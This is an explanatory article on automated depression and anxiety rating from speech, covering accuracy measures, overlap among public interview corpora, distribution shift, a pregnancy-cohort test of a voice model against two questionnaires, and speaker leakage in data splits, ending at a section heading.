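# Automated depression and anxiety rating from speech: testing whether it holds across clinical populations and interview protocols

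## What a speech-based rating is and how its accuracy is measured

Automated depression and anxiety rating from speech uses software to estimate, from a recording of someone talking, whether that person is depressed or anxious, or how severely. The software may analyze the sound of the voice, the words, or both. Researchers mostly propose it as a screening aid, because a psychiatric assessment takes a trained clinician and a long conversation, while a recording is cheap to make and a program can rate thousands of them. Universities do most of the published work, but companies, including the American firm Kintsugi, have also built products.

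Speech-based rating relies on the observation that many depressed people sound different. Muntean-Codrea, Nemeș and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Screening of Depression and Anxiety Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, list the usual changes: pitch varies less, the voice loses energy, speech slows, pauses lengthen and articulation worsens. They attribute these to changes in the brain circuits that control movement and emotion. Researchers have studied anxiety far less; of the 37 model evaluations that met the paper's criteria, 36 concerned depression and one anxiety.

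### From recording to score

DAIC-WOZ is a collection of recorded interviews from the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies (USC ICT). In an interview, a volunteer sits alone in a room and talks for about 15 minutes to Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer controlled by a person in another room. A head-mounted microphone records the volunteer's voice at 16,000 samples a second. USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Depression Database*, the documentation for the recordings, notes that this microphone also picks up a little of Ellie's voice, so the first step is to split the recording into speaking turns and keep only the volunteer's.

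Next, software measures the sound at short intervals, every 10 milliseconds in the files that come with DAIC-WOZ. Pitch is the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Jitter is the variation in length from one vibration to the next, and shimmer is the corresponding variation in loudness; both tend to rise when a voice is rough or unsteady. The software also times the silences to measure pauses. Spectral coefficients, usually mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), summarize how energy is spread across frequencies in a dozen or so numbers. They reflect the shape of the speaker's mouth and throat, but also the microphone and the room.

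A sixteen-minute interview contains close to 100,000 of these steps, so software has to summarise them. One standard summary, eGeMAPS, has 88 measures of pitch, voice quality and spectrum. USC ICT's *E-DAIC Depression Database*, the manual for a larger version of the collection, describes files that summarise such measures over four-second blocks. A classifier, which can be as simple as logistic regression, then learns which combinations of numbers go with depression in the training recordings. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues found hand-picked acoustic measures of this kind in 21 of their 37 evaluations.

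A pretrained speech encoder removes the need to choose features by hand. It is a neural network already trained on a large amount of other speech for another purpose, such as speech recognition (wav2vec 2.0) or telling speakers apart (x-vector networks). The encoder turns each stretch of audio into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and the classifier learns from those. Embeddings can capture things that no one thought to measure, but no single number in the list has a meaning like "pitch", so it is hard to tell what the classifier is using.

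Transcript-based models use only the words, not the sound. A speech recogniser transcribes the conversation, a second program marks who spoke when, and a language model turns the text into embeddings for a classifier. These steps introduce errors before any rating starts. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) ran a current recogniser on the participants' speech in E-DAIC, the larger version of DAIC-WOZ, and found a word error rate of 15.3% against the transcripts supplied with the dataset. An older recogniser had produced those transcripts, so the figure measures the difference between two recognisers' output.

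The newest approach asks a large language model for a rating based on the transcript. In *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, Ishikawa and Duke (2026) told the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to act as an expert in psychiatric diagnosis, estimate the person's answer to each item of a depression questionnaire, add up the item scores and give a probability of depression between 0 and 1. The model had no training on their recordings.

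Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, put 23 separate questions about each DAIC-WOZ transcript to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, such as how much the participant expressed trouble sleeping, each answered from 0 to 10. A linear regression, fitted on 140 interviews, turned the 23 answers into a severity estimate on a 24-point scale. On 46 other interviews, its estimates were off by 2.91 points on average. Asking the model one direct question about severity gave an average error of 3.51. Asking about politics, music and food gave 5.12, a rough baseline for estimates made with almost no information about the person's mood.

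A model often rates many short pieces of one interview, and the developer has to combine these ratings into one score per person, by averaging or by majority vote. The score can be a classification, which labels the person a case or not, or a severity estimate, which places the person on a scale. Classification is much more common. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a systematic review of text-based models by Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, found it in 100 of 129 results.

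### What the score is compared with

The labels used to train and test a model come from an outcome instrument, which may be a self-report questionnaire, a clinician-rated scale, or a diagnostic interview.

| Instrument | Who rates | What it asks | Range and usual cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 | The person | Eight symptoms over two weeks: loss of interest, low mood, sleep, tiredness, appetite, feeling a failure, poor concentration, slowed or restless movement | 0–24; mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15, severe from 20 |
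| PHQ-9 | The person | The same, plus thoughts of death or self-harm | 0–27; as PHQ-8 |
| GAD-7 | The person | Seven anxiety symptoms over two weeks, such as worry that is hard to control | 0–21; 5, 10 and 15 |
| BDI-II | The person | 21 groups of statements about mood, guilt, self-criticism and bodily symptoms over two weeks | 0–63; 14, 20 and 29 |
| EPDS | The person | Ten questions about the past week, for use around childbirth | 0–30; between 10 and 13 for a possible case |
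| HAMD-17 | A clinician | 17 items, with much weight on sleep, anxiety and bodily complaints | 0–52; 8, 17 and 24 |
| Structured diagnostic interview, such as the MINI | A clinician or trained interviewer | Fixed questions that check the formal criteria for a disorder | Diagnosis present or absent |

The PHQ-8 matters most here because both DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC use it. The cut-offs in the table come from *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019), which introduced E-DAIC for a research competition. The usual cut-off for a yes/no label is 10, but sources differ on whether a score of exactly 10 counts as depressed. It does in the official documentation, while *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) gives the rule as above 10.

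Most published results in this field therefore rest on self-reports rather than diagnoses. *Multimodal Depression Detection Through Conversational Interactions with an Emotion-Aware Social Robot* gives the PHQ-8 a sensitivity and specificity of about 88% at the cut-off of 10, meaning that it flags about 88% of people with the disorder and about 12% of people without it. In a group of 100 people of whom ten have major depression, it would flag about nine of the ten and about eleven of the other ninety. More than half of the people labelled "depressed" would not have the disorder, and a model that reproduced the labels perfectly would make the same mistakes.

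Muntean-Codrea and colleagues considered the problem serious enough to exclude DAIC-WOZ from their review. That is defensible for a review about clinical diagnosis but goes too far as a general rule, because a questionnaire score is a reasonable target for a model meant to predict questionnaire scores. The problem arises when researchers train a model on PHQ-8 scores and then describe it as detecting major depressive disorder.

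### Accuracy in a group of ten people

Suppose an outcome instrument classifies four of ten people as cases and six as non-cases. A model gives each person a score between 0 and 1. The cases score 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30, and the non-cases score 0.60, 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (also written AUROC), depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. Four cases and six non-cases make 24 pairs. The cases at 0.90 and 0.70 score higher than all six non-cases, the case at 0.40 scores higher than five, and the case at 0.30 scores higher than four. The case scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, so the AUC is 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

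The other common measures need a cut-off, a score at or above which the model flags someone as a case. Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. At a cut-off of 0.50, the model flags two of the four cases and one of the six non-cases, so sensitivity is 2 out of 4 and specificity is 5 out of 6.

F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged people who really are cases:

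F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

At a cutoff of 0.50 there are two hits, one false alarm and two misses, so F1 for cases is 4/7, or 0.57. The same calculation for non-cases gives 10/13, or 0.77. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.67. It weights both groups equally, so a large number of non-cases can't mask poor performance on the cases.

Now move the cut-off and leave the model alone.

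| Cut-off | Cases caught | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.875 |
| 0.30 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.875 |

Macro-F1 rises from 0.60 to 0.80, while AUC stays the same because the ranking of people has not changed. The reverse case is more worrying when a model moves to a new clinic. If every score there were half as large, perhaps because of a quieter microphone, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same. But at a cut-off of 0.50 the model would flag nobody, and macro-F1 would fall to 0.375.

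AUC and macro-F1 can also rank real models differently. Ishikawa and Duke tested several models on E-DAIC, holding out one participant at a time and training on the rest where training was needed. The prompted language model on its own had an AUC of 0.825 and a macro-F1 of 0.686. A trained model that combined the language model's rating with features of the transcript had a lower AUC, 0.768, but a higher macro-F1, 0.723. Which model is better depends on whether the user wants a ranking or a decision. The language model's best cut-off was about 0.15, far below the 0.5 that many papers use by default.

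Macro-F1 also has no fixed score for guessing. By Ishikawa and Duke's figures, E-DAIC has 86 cases and 189 non-cases. A program that called everyone healthy would be right 69% of the time and get a macro-F1 of 0.41, while one that called everyone depressed would get 0.24. These baselines are useful for judging a reported score in the 0.40s.

For severity estimates, mean absolute error is the average error in points, and root mean squared error gives large errors more weight. Both can make a model look more accurate than it is when most people score low, as they do in E-DAIC, because a model that always predicts a low score will seldom be far off. Ringeval and colleagues instead ranked competition entries by the concordance correlation coefficient, which reaches 1 only when the predictions match the true scores and falls if they are all too high or bunched around the middle. Even an average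 error of three points on a 24-point scale is enough to move someone from 8 to 11, across the cutoff for a yes/no label.

### The public corpora

A corpus is a collection of recordings with depression or anxiety labels, gathered under one procedure, called its protocol. The protocol covers whom the researchers recruited, what they asked people to say, who asked, and how they recorded and labelled the speech. The elicitation task is what the speaker has to do, such as answer questions or read a passage aloud. Seven corpora come up repeatedly.

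| Corpus | People | Language | Task and interviewer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 189 | English | Interview by an animated character under human control | PHQ-8 |
| E-DAIC | 275 | English | The same interview, with the character under human or software control | PHQ-8 |
| ANDROIDS | 116 in the interview task | Italian | Interview by a person who says little; also reading a story aloud | Clinician's diagnosis |
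| CMDC | 78 | Chinese | Semi-structured interview | MINI |
| MODMA | 52 with audio | Chinese | Interview, reading aloud, describing pictures | Clinical diagnosis |
| PDCH | 100 | Chinese | Consultation with a clinician | HAMD-17 |
| EATD | 162 | Chinese | General interview | Self-Rating Depression Scale, a questionnaire |

The seven datasets together include fewer than 800 people, counting those in DAIC-WOZ only once. They also cover very different groups. MODMA and ANDROIDS compare diagnosed patients with healthy controls. According to *SIGMA* (2026), E-DAIC's organisers recruited veterans and members of the general public through online advertisements and flyers. Its participants therefore span the whole range of severity, though most score low.

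Papers can describe the same corpus differently. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues describe MODMA as a corpus of clinically diagnosed patients, while another review, *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models to Screen*, lists its label as the PHQ-9. Ishikawa and Duke count 86 depressed participants in E-DAIC, but *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (2026) reports about 3.2 healthy participants to each depressed one, which implies roughly 66. Faulty labels may explain part of the difference. Watawana and colleagues found and corrected several yes/no labels in E-DAIC that contradicted the participant's questionnaire score. Two papers that both use E-DAIC may therefore be scoring their models against different labels.

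About 69% of E-DAIC is DAIC-WOZ, so good results on both are not an independent replication. Papers often present them as two benchmarks, as *EviDep* (2026) does. DAIC-WOZ consists of sessions 300 to 492, minus four that its makers excluded, which leaves 189. The E-DAIC manual gives the same range for its human-controlled sessions and adds a new series, numbered 600 to 718, in which software runs the interviewer. Lee and colleagues count 86 interviews in the new series. Adding these to the 189 gives 275, the full size of E-DAIC.

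E-DAIC's official test set contains 56 people, all from the new series, so a model trained only on DAIC-WOZ can be tested on it without overlap. The remaining 219 people, used for training and development, must therefore be the 189 from DAIC-WOZ plus 30 new ones. A model trained on E-DAIC and tested on DAIC-WOZ is likely to be tested on people from its own training data, unless someone has removed them first. The social-robot study trained on E-DAIC and used DAIC-WOZ to "assess generalizability". *Use and Performance of Language-based Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models to Screen* credits one model with external validation, a test on data from elsewhere, although DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC are the only two corpora it lists for that model.

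The reverse test is sounder. Lee and colleagues trained on DAIC-WOZ alone and tested on the 86 new interviews, where the average error was 2.86 points, almost the same as before. Because the people interviewed were new, the result is a fair sign that the model had not just memorised its training set. But they came from the same recruitment effort, had the same kind of interview with the same character, and filled in the same questionnaire. Only the way the interviewer was controlled had changed, so this was a much weaker test than one in another clinic would be.

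This matters more because DAIC is so widely used. In their preprint, Fisher and colleagues found that 73 of 129 results (57%) came from DAIC or a corpus derived from it. Ishikawa and Duke cite the version published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 for a count of 73 of 131 (56%). By either count, more than half of the review's results come from at most 275 people who talked to Ellie. The review covers text models, but Ishikawa and Duke also cite a 2024 meta-analysis of speech models in which DAIC-WOZ was the most-used dataset.

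Fisher and colleagues tried to correct for this by taking one representative result per dataset. They arrived at a pooled accuracy of 80%, but the individual results varied enormously. Of the study features they examined one at a time, only the source of the text explained a significant part of the variation. Accuracy was 84% for structured clinical interviews and 70% for conversations between therapists and patients, though the second figure came from only two studies. They suggest that direct questions about mood draw out clearer signs of depression, which would mean that part of a model's measured accuracy is due to the interview.

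A model may score well on DAIC-WOZ because it has learned how depressed people talk, or because it has learned how volunteers in one American city answer one animated character, whose scripted questions can themselves reveal who is depressed. A high score on this one corpus doesn't show which of these the model has learned.

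## Stating the claim: which people, which speaking task, which questionnaire

The next step is to test the model on a second corpus, which will usually differ from DAIC-WOZ in its speakers, speaking task and questionnaire all at once. If the AUC drops from 0.80 to 0.60, any of these differences could be the reason. Even if it stays at 0.80, the result holds only for that new combination and may not hold for the next. A claim that the model generalizes can therefore be tested only if it specifies the people, the speaking task and the questionnaire.

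Medical statisticians Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) similarly argue in *Targeted validation* that no prediction model should be called "valid" without saying for which population and setting. Their example is T-MACS, which estimates the chance of a heart attack in people who come to an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from one Manchester hospital and tested it in others nearby. Those tests are good evidence for Manchester, but a London hospital would need its own test, and a later test in Australia and New Zealand is of little help to either city.

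The evaluator also has to specify the speaking task, because a recording depends on what the person was asked to do. *Voice and speech as digital biomarkers of mental health* (Uy, Shaaban and Arnaout, 2026) cites a study in which people's descriptions of a picture predicted how lonely they were, while free storytelling by the same people did not.

The claim should name the outcome instrument because depression has no single standard measure. Of the 68 studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, 23 used a diagnosis under the American psychiatric manual, 19 used the Hamilton scale, 18 used the PHQ-8 or PHQ-9 and 13 used the Beck inventory. Many used more than one. Depression questionnaires also differ in the symptoms they cover. *Observer-Independent Assessment of Content Overlap in Mental Health Questionnaires* compared pairs of adult depression questionnaires by dividing the number of symptoms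 that both cover by the number that at least one covers. The average was 0.574, so a typical pair shares little more than half its symptoms.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) describe shifts by which part of the relation between the inputs, X, and the label, Y, has changed. For speech, X is the set of measurements from the recording and Y is case or non-case.

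A change in recording equipment can alter P(X|Y), the distribution of measurements among people with a given label. If a model learned from people wearing a head-mounted microphone and a clinic then uses it over the telephone, the same depressed patient will produce different spectral coefficients even if their mood hasn't changed. A new speaking task can have the same effect, since people pause and vary their pitch differently when they read aloud than when they talk.

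The prevalence of depression, P(Y), can change while the way people with and without depression sound, P(X|Y), stays the same. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. In E-DAIC, where 86 of 275 people are cases by Ishikawa and Duke's count, nearly two-thirds of the people it flagged would be cases. In a general practice where 10% of patients are depressed, fewer than a third would be. The AUC would be the same in both places, so it would not show this drop.

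The meaning of the label can also change, so that the same measurements go with a different answer and P(Y|X) changes. Butler and colleagues give the example of sepsis, whose official definition shifted from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, which changed who counted as having it. In speech, a woman might sound lively but sleep badly, have no appetite and be exhausted. Those three symptoms can add up to nine points on the PHQ-8, and a little restlessness would bring her to the usual cut-off of 10. With the same recording, she might score close to zero on the EPDS, which is mostly about mood and worry.

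Butler and colleagues warn that in healthcare, several of these things usually change together, and the right remedy depends on the cause. They describe an imaginary hospital where a sepsis model from elsewhere fails. Investigators reweight the data to allow for differences between the two hospitals, but this helps little because the hospitals use different monitors. They should have calibrated the measurements instead. Someone who knows only that a speech model's AUC has fallen likewise can't tell which remedy it needs.

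### A model trained on pregnant women

For *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) recruited 390 women in the United States, all about 22 weeks pregnant, through an online survey panel. Each woman made four recordings in a web browser: a ten-second sound check, a minute about her pregnancy, two minutes of reading a set passage aloud, and a minute on an unrelated topic, whether the world is getting better or worse. For the pregnancy recording, the women described the past month, "focusing on your emotions and feelings". *Voice biomarkers of perinatal depression* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same cohort, gives the prompts. After recording, the women filled in both the PHQ-8 and a modified EPDS, so the researchers could change the questionnaire used as the label while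 keeping the speakers and the speech the same.

The researchers registered their main test in advance, which stopped them from choosing the most flattering result. They asked whether recordings of the reading passage, combined with public data on health and living conditions in the women's zip codes, could identify women who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Software took 375 acoustic measurements from each recording, kept the 20 most closely related to the PHQ-8 label, and passed them to a logistic regression. A second regression did the same with 330 numbers describing the zip code, and the final score was the average of the two regressions' outputs.

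They also guarded against leakage, where information about the test set reaches the model during training and inflates its score. They removed 31 women who had submitted two sessions within minutes of each other, since the same voice might otherwise have appeared in both training and test data. After further exclusions for missing audio and unmatched zip codes, 316 women remained. The researchers split them into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test group. Each time, they chose the 20 measurements again, using only the training groups.

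The software was checked by running it with shuffled labels and, separately, with random numbers in place of the measurements. An AUC well above 0.5 in either run would have revealed a fault. The AUCs were 0.508 and 0.504.

On the registered test, the model's AUC was 0.494 (95% confidence interval 0.431 to 0.560), close to the 0.5 expected from chance. It flagged 64% of the cases and 62% of the non-cases. The voice measurements alone did no better, with an AUC of 0.452.

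Wiley and colleagues also tested all 16 combinations of the four recordings and four labels, which came from applying two cut-offs to each of two questionnaires. The best AUC was 0.550, or 0.569 when a program searched for the best type of model. With 16 attempts, about one should look statistically significant by chance, and one did in the automated search. That result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of attempts.

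A year earlier, the same team had reported much better AUCs of 0.71 against the PHQ-8 and 0.80 against the EPDS (Wiley et al., 2025). These came from the opinion recordings, using features of both the transcript and the sound. But the EPDS test set had only 20 women, five of them non-cases, so each non-case accounted for a fifth of the AUC. The 2025 report also counted 446 participants, whereas the 2026 paper counts 446 sessions from 390 people, so some women may have been in both the training and test sets. The 2026 paper does not show which correction removed the apparent accuracy, but its estimate is far more trustworthy.

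The researchers then applied the pregnancy model, unchanged, to DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, where its AUCs were 0.505 and 0.478. These results are weak evidence about transfer because the model could not rank women from its own cohort either.

### The same recordings with two questionnaires

The more informative test used a model that works in at least one setting. Kintsugi built its open Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM) by retraining OpenAI's Whisper speech recognizer on speech from about 35,000 people. Wiley and colleagues used DAM without retraining it, recalibrating it or setting a new cut-off.

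| People | Speech | Label | AUC (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 adults in DAIC-WOZ | Interview | PHQ-8 | 0.706 (0.620–0.785) |
| 219 adults in E-DAIC | Interview | PHQ-8 | 0.708 (0.627–0.789) |
| 136 pregnant women | Browser recordings | PHQ-8 | 0.510 (0.411–0.609) |
| The same 136 women | The same recordings | Modified EPDS | 0.645 (0.541–0.744) |

Although Wiley and colleagues call the corpora independent, 189 of the 219 people in the E-DAIC sample are also in DAIC-WOZ. The two interview results are therefore really one, and it is no surprise that their AUCs agree to within 0.002.

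The sample has 136 pregnant women because many recordings contained less speech than DAM requires. The model did no better than chance against the PHQ-8 but ranked the same women better than chance against the modified EPDS. Because both AUCs come from the same women, the researchers tested the difference between them directly rather than checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, which they do. They drew women at random from the 136, allowing repeats, and calculated the difference between the two AUCs for each draw. After 10,000 draws, the difference was 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.019 to 0.248. It was similar when they defined the sample more loosely (0.138 with 149 women) or more strictly (0.127 with 115).

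The team would have reported that DAM fails in pregnancy if it had given only the PHQ-8, and that DAM works if it had given only the EPDS. With the EPDS alone, it might also have reported that DAM works about as well as in the interviews, because the samples are too small to tell 0.645 and 0.706 apart.

### Why the questionnaire might matter

Wiley and colleagues suggest that DAM responds to emotional distress and that pregnancy makes distress harder to detect with the PHQ-8. Four of the PHQ-8's eight items concern sleep, tiredness, appetite and slowed or restless movement. Pregnancy and several medical conditions can affect all four without a change in mood.

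*Comparing the factor structures and reliabilities of the EPDS and the PHQ-9* (Stefana, Langfus and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1,166 pregnant people in Italy, gives this some support. On the PHQ-9, poor sleep and fatigue tended to occur together and somewhat apart from low mood and feelings of worthlessness. On the EPDS, whose wording links lost sleep to unhappiness, poor sleep went with sadness and crying. Still, most of the reliable variation on each questionnaire came from one general factor, so the bodily items do not make the PHQ-9 useless in pregnancy.

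Kintsugi trained DAM on PHQ-9 scores, according to the model's documentation, *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, by Abramenko, Stein and Vaz. The model therefore failed against almost the same questionnaire it was trained on, and did better against one that was not used in its training. Using the same questionnaire in training and testing is evidently not enough if the answers mean something different in the new population.

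Wiley and colleagues also compared DAM's score with each of the 17 questionnaire items. The highest correlation was with crying, at 0.26, followed by sadness (0.21), feeling overwhelmed (0.20) and anxiety (0.19), all from the EPDS. Only the correlation with crying remained significant after correction for testing 17 items, and it accounts for about 7% of the variation.

Some of the item results fit the explanation badly. If DAM picks up sadness, its score should also correlate with the PHQ-8 item on low mood, however many bodily items surround it, but it did not. The highest correlation on the PHQ-8 was 0.11, with tiredness, a bodily symptom, and the others were near zero or slightly negative. Loss of enjoyment, a core symptom of depression that is not bodily, had no meaningful positive correlation on either questionnaire. The results are consistent with a model that responds to some kinds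 of distress, but they do little to show that bodily symptoms caused the failure, an idea the researchers themselves call a hypothesis.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because changing the questionnaire changed how many women counted as cases as well as which questions they answered. At a cut-off of 10, 55.8% of the main sample were cases on the PHQ-8 and 73.5% on the modified EPDS. The agreement between the two labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.41) implies that about 28% of the women were cases on only one questionnaire, most of them on the EPDS. Non-cases on the EPDS were the least distressed quarter of the sample, and such people may be easier for a model to separate from everyone else.

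The cut-off is probably only part of the explanation, though. In an analysis that used full scores instead of a cut-off, DAM's rating rose with the EPDS score among women with the same PHQ-8 score (a partial correlation of 0.28), but fell slightly as the PHQ-8 score rose among women with the same EPDS score (−0.18).

### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers did not plan this comparison in advance. Its P value of 0.02 is not adjusted for the other comparisons they made or could have made, and the lower end of the confidence interval, 0.019, is close to no difference. The finding that DAM beats chance against the modified EPDS is firmer, because it remained significant after correction for ten tests of the model on the pregnant women. The difference between the questionnaires needs a preregistered replication.

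The team also modified the EPDS, leaving out its last item, on self-harm, because no clinician was on hand to respond to a worrying answer. The omission hardly matters, since Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Individual participant data meta-analysis to compare EPDS accuracy to detect major depression*, pooled data on 10,906 women from 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.998 between scores with and without the item.

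The altered answers are a bigger concern. The published EPDS gives each question its own set of answers, but the survey offered the same four for every question, from "Yes, all of the time" to "No, not at all". The researchers had to rescore the responses item by item and warn that the faulty totals looked just like valid ones. After rescoring, the items were consistent with one another and the total correlated with the PHQ-8 at 0.66, which suggests that this version measures depressive symptoms reasonably well. But nobody has validated a cut-off of 10 for it. So the comparison is better evidence that the choice of questionnaire matters than that DAM works with the EPDS as clinics use it.

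The women are also unlikely to resemble patients at an ordinary antenatal clinic. Pooled estimates put depression in pregnancy at about 21%, far below the 55.8% who reached the PHQ-8 cut-off here. In the 2025 report by Wiley and colleagues, 73% of the cohort reported smoking or vaping at least occasionally, and smoking affects the voice. The AUCs may therefore not hold in a clinic, although the comparison between questionnaires is not biased, because both labels describe the same women.

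### What the study can and cannot separate

The third and fourth rows of the table differ only in the outcome instrument, including its answer format and the severity of its cut-off. The drop from 0.706 in the interviews to 0.510 in pregnancy is much harder to interpret, because the questionnaire is the same but the interviews had men and women talking to an animated character in a laboratory, while the pregnancy group had pregnant women talking to a web browser.

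Wiley and colleagues ruled out sex and audio format as explanations. DAM reached 0.657 among the women in DAIC-WOZ, not significantly below its 0.708 among the men, and converting the browser recordings to the format of the interviews made almost no difference. Pregnancy, age, recruitment, task and surroundings remain mixed together as possible explanations. A program given the 20 acoustic measurements from the pregnancy model distinguished the pregnancy recordings from those in DAIC-WOZ with an AUC of 0.89. The two sets of recordings clearly sound different, but this result does not show which factors are responsible.

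In the pregnancy cohort, DAM's performance may have depended on the speaking task. Against the modified EPDS, it reached 0.653 on the accounts of pregnancy, 0.597 on the opinions and 0.544 on the reading passage. Wiley and colleagues note that this order follows how closely each task resembles DAM's training speech, which they describe as spontaneous talk about personal experience. Kintsugi's own description of the data, *dam-dataset*, makes this explanation less convincing. People spoke for about a minute on subjects unrelated to mental health, such as a favorite hobby or sport, and giving an opinion about the state of the world seems at least as close to that as describing one's feelings about a pregnancy. Perhaps a question about feelings brings more feeling into the voice. Chance could also explain the order, because the researchers did not formally compare the tasks and even the highest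 and lowest results have overlapping confidence intervals (0.550–0.753 and 0.434–0.651).

To separate the effects of population and task, a study would have to record pregnant women and other adults doing the same tasks on the same equipment, and give everyone both questionnaires.

### Writing the claim down

DAM's documentation is an example of a loosely stated claim. Abramenko and colleagues list its intended uses as mental health research, clinical decision support and continuous monitoring. They limit it to recordings of one person speaking English, preferably for at least 30 seconds, and say that its scores correspond to the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. They don't specify a patient group or a speaking task, so a clinic cannot tell whether any published test applies to its patients.

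Sperrin and colleagues recommend working in the opposite order: decide on the intended use, then look for data that match it. Where no such data exist, the evaluator should describe the difference, which they call a validation gap. For a clinic that wanted to screen pregnant patients with DAM, the gap would include the online panel and the altered EPDS. The claim that the pregnancy data do support is much narrower:

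The claim covers women from a US online panel who are about 22 weeks pregnant. Each woman talks about her pregnancy for one minute, and DAM produces a depression score from the recording. This score ranks women who score 10 or more on a modified nine-item EPDS above those who score lower, with an AUC of about 0.65 (95% CI 0.55 to 0.75). The claim is for research use only, not for deciding anyone's care.

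## Splitting the data so that speakers and repeated tuning do not inflate the result

An evaluator needs to test the model on people whose speech was not used to build it. The usual way to do this is to divide one corpus into a training set, for building the model, and a test set, for scoring it. The score will be too high if the same people end up in both sets or if the developer uses the test set to make choices about the model.

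### How one voice ends up in both sets

DAIC-WOZ has 189 interviews, which is very few for a neural network to learn from, so developers often cut each interview into short segments. With five participant utterances per segment, this gives about 6,500 segments, or roughly 35 per person. All of a person's segments carry the same label, because each participant filled in the PHQ-8 only once.

Suppose the developer randomly assigns 80% of the segments to the training set and the rest to the test set. The chance that all 35 of one person's segments land in the training set is 0.8³⁵, or about 1 in 2,500, so almost everyone appears in both sets, typically with 28 segments in the training set and seven in the test set. During training, the model can learn to associate a particular voice with the label "depressed". It can then label that person's test segments correctly by recognizing the voice.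 This is called participant, speaker or subject leakage. The voice is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in one corpus without being a sign of depression.

Some speech measures identify the speaker much better than they indicate depression. Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity*, measured pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length in two halves of each DAIC-WOZ interview. Correlations between the halves ranged from 0.84 to 0.996, while none of the four measures had a correlation above 0.044 with the PHQ-8 score. A model that combines many measures may find a stronger link to depression. Some of the agreement between halves may also come from the microphone, which stays the same throughout an interview.

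In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues built a classifier that only compares recordings. The recordings came from Bridge2AI, a North American collection in which patients at specialty clinics read the same passage aloud. They cut each recording in half and summarized each half as 60 spectral coefficients. The classifier then gave each second half the majority label of the five most similar first halves in the training set. When the training and test sets contained different people, it detected 42% of the cases. When the training set could include the test speakers' own first halves, it detected 60%, while specificity stayed at 68%.

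### One test set, with and without familiar speakers

An earlier study from the group that made the pitch measurements shows how much leakage can inflate a modern speech encoder's results. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) randomly picked 38 of the 189 DAIC-WOZ participants and split each one's segments in half. They tested every model on one half from each person, 714 segments in total. They trained one version of each model on 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. For the second version, they replaced 714 of those training segments with the 38 test speakers' remaining segments, which kept the amount of training data the same.

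| Model | Accuracy, new speakers | Accuracy, familiar speakers | Familiar speakers correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, encoder left unchanged | 54.06% | 76.75% | 95.94% |
| wav2vec 2.0, encoder retrained on the labels | 58.74% | 97.65% | 90.95% |
| wav2vec 2.0, retrained, using all its layers | 70.31% | 98.31% | 94.96% |
| XLS-R (a multilingual wav2vec) with eGeMAPS, retrained | 58.68% | 66.99% | 4.62% |

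The last column gives the accuracy of a second classifier trained to identify the speaker, for which chance accuracy is 2.63%. Where that classifier succeeded, testing on speakers who were also in the training data raised the depression classifier's score by 23 to 39 points, compared with eight points where it failed.

The results for new speakers are worse than they look. Another version of the XLS-R model scored 54.76% in both conditions, and its accuracy and F1 match those of a program that gives every segment the same answer. A result of 58.74% is therefore only four points better than that program's. The third model's 70.31% is more promising, but it comes from one random choice of 38 people and has no confidence interval.

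Yeh and colleagues compare the familiar-speaker condition to a repeat diagnosis, where a clinic already has recordings of the patient. The comparison is loose because DAIC-WOZ has only one interview per person. Both halves of an interview share the same microphone, room and mood as well as the same voice, so the experiment cannot show whether the model is recognizing the speaker or the session. A real patient may also have recovered since the last visit, and a model that reproduced the old label would then be wrong.

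Either way, the remedy is a participant-disjoint split, in which nobody appears in both sets. The developer divides the people between the sets before cutting up their interviews.

### How common leakage is, and what else it damages

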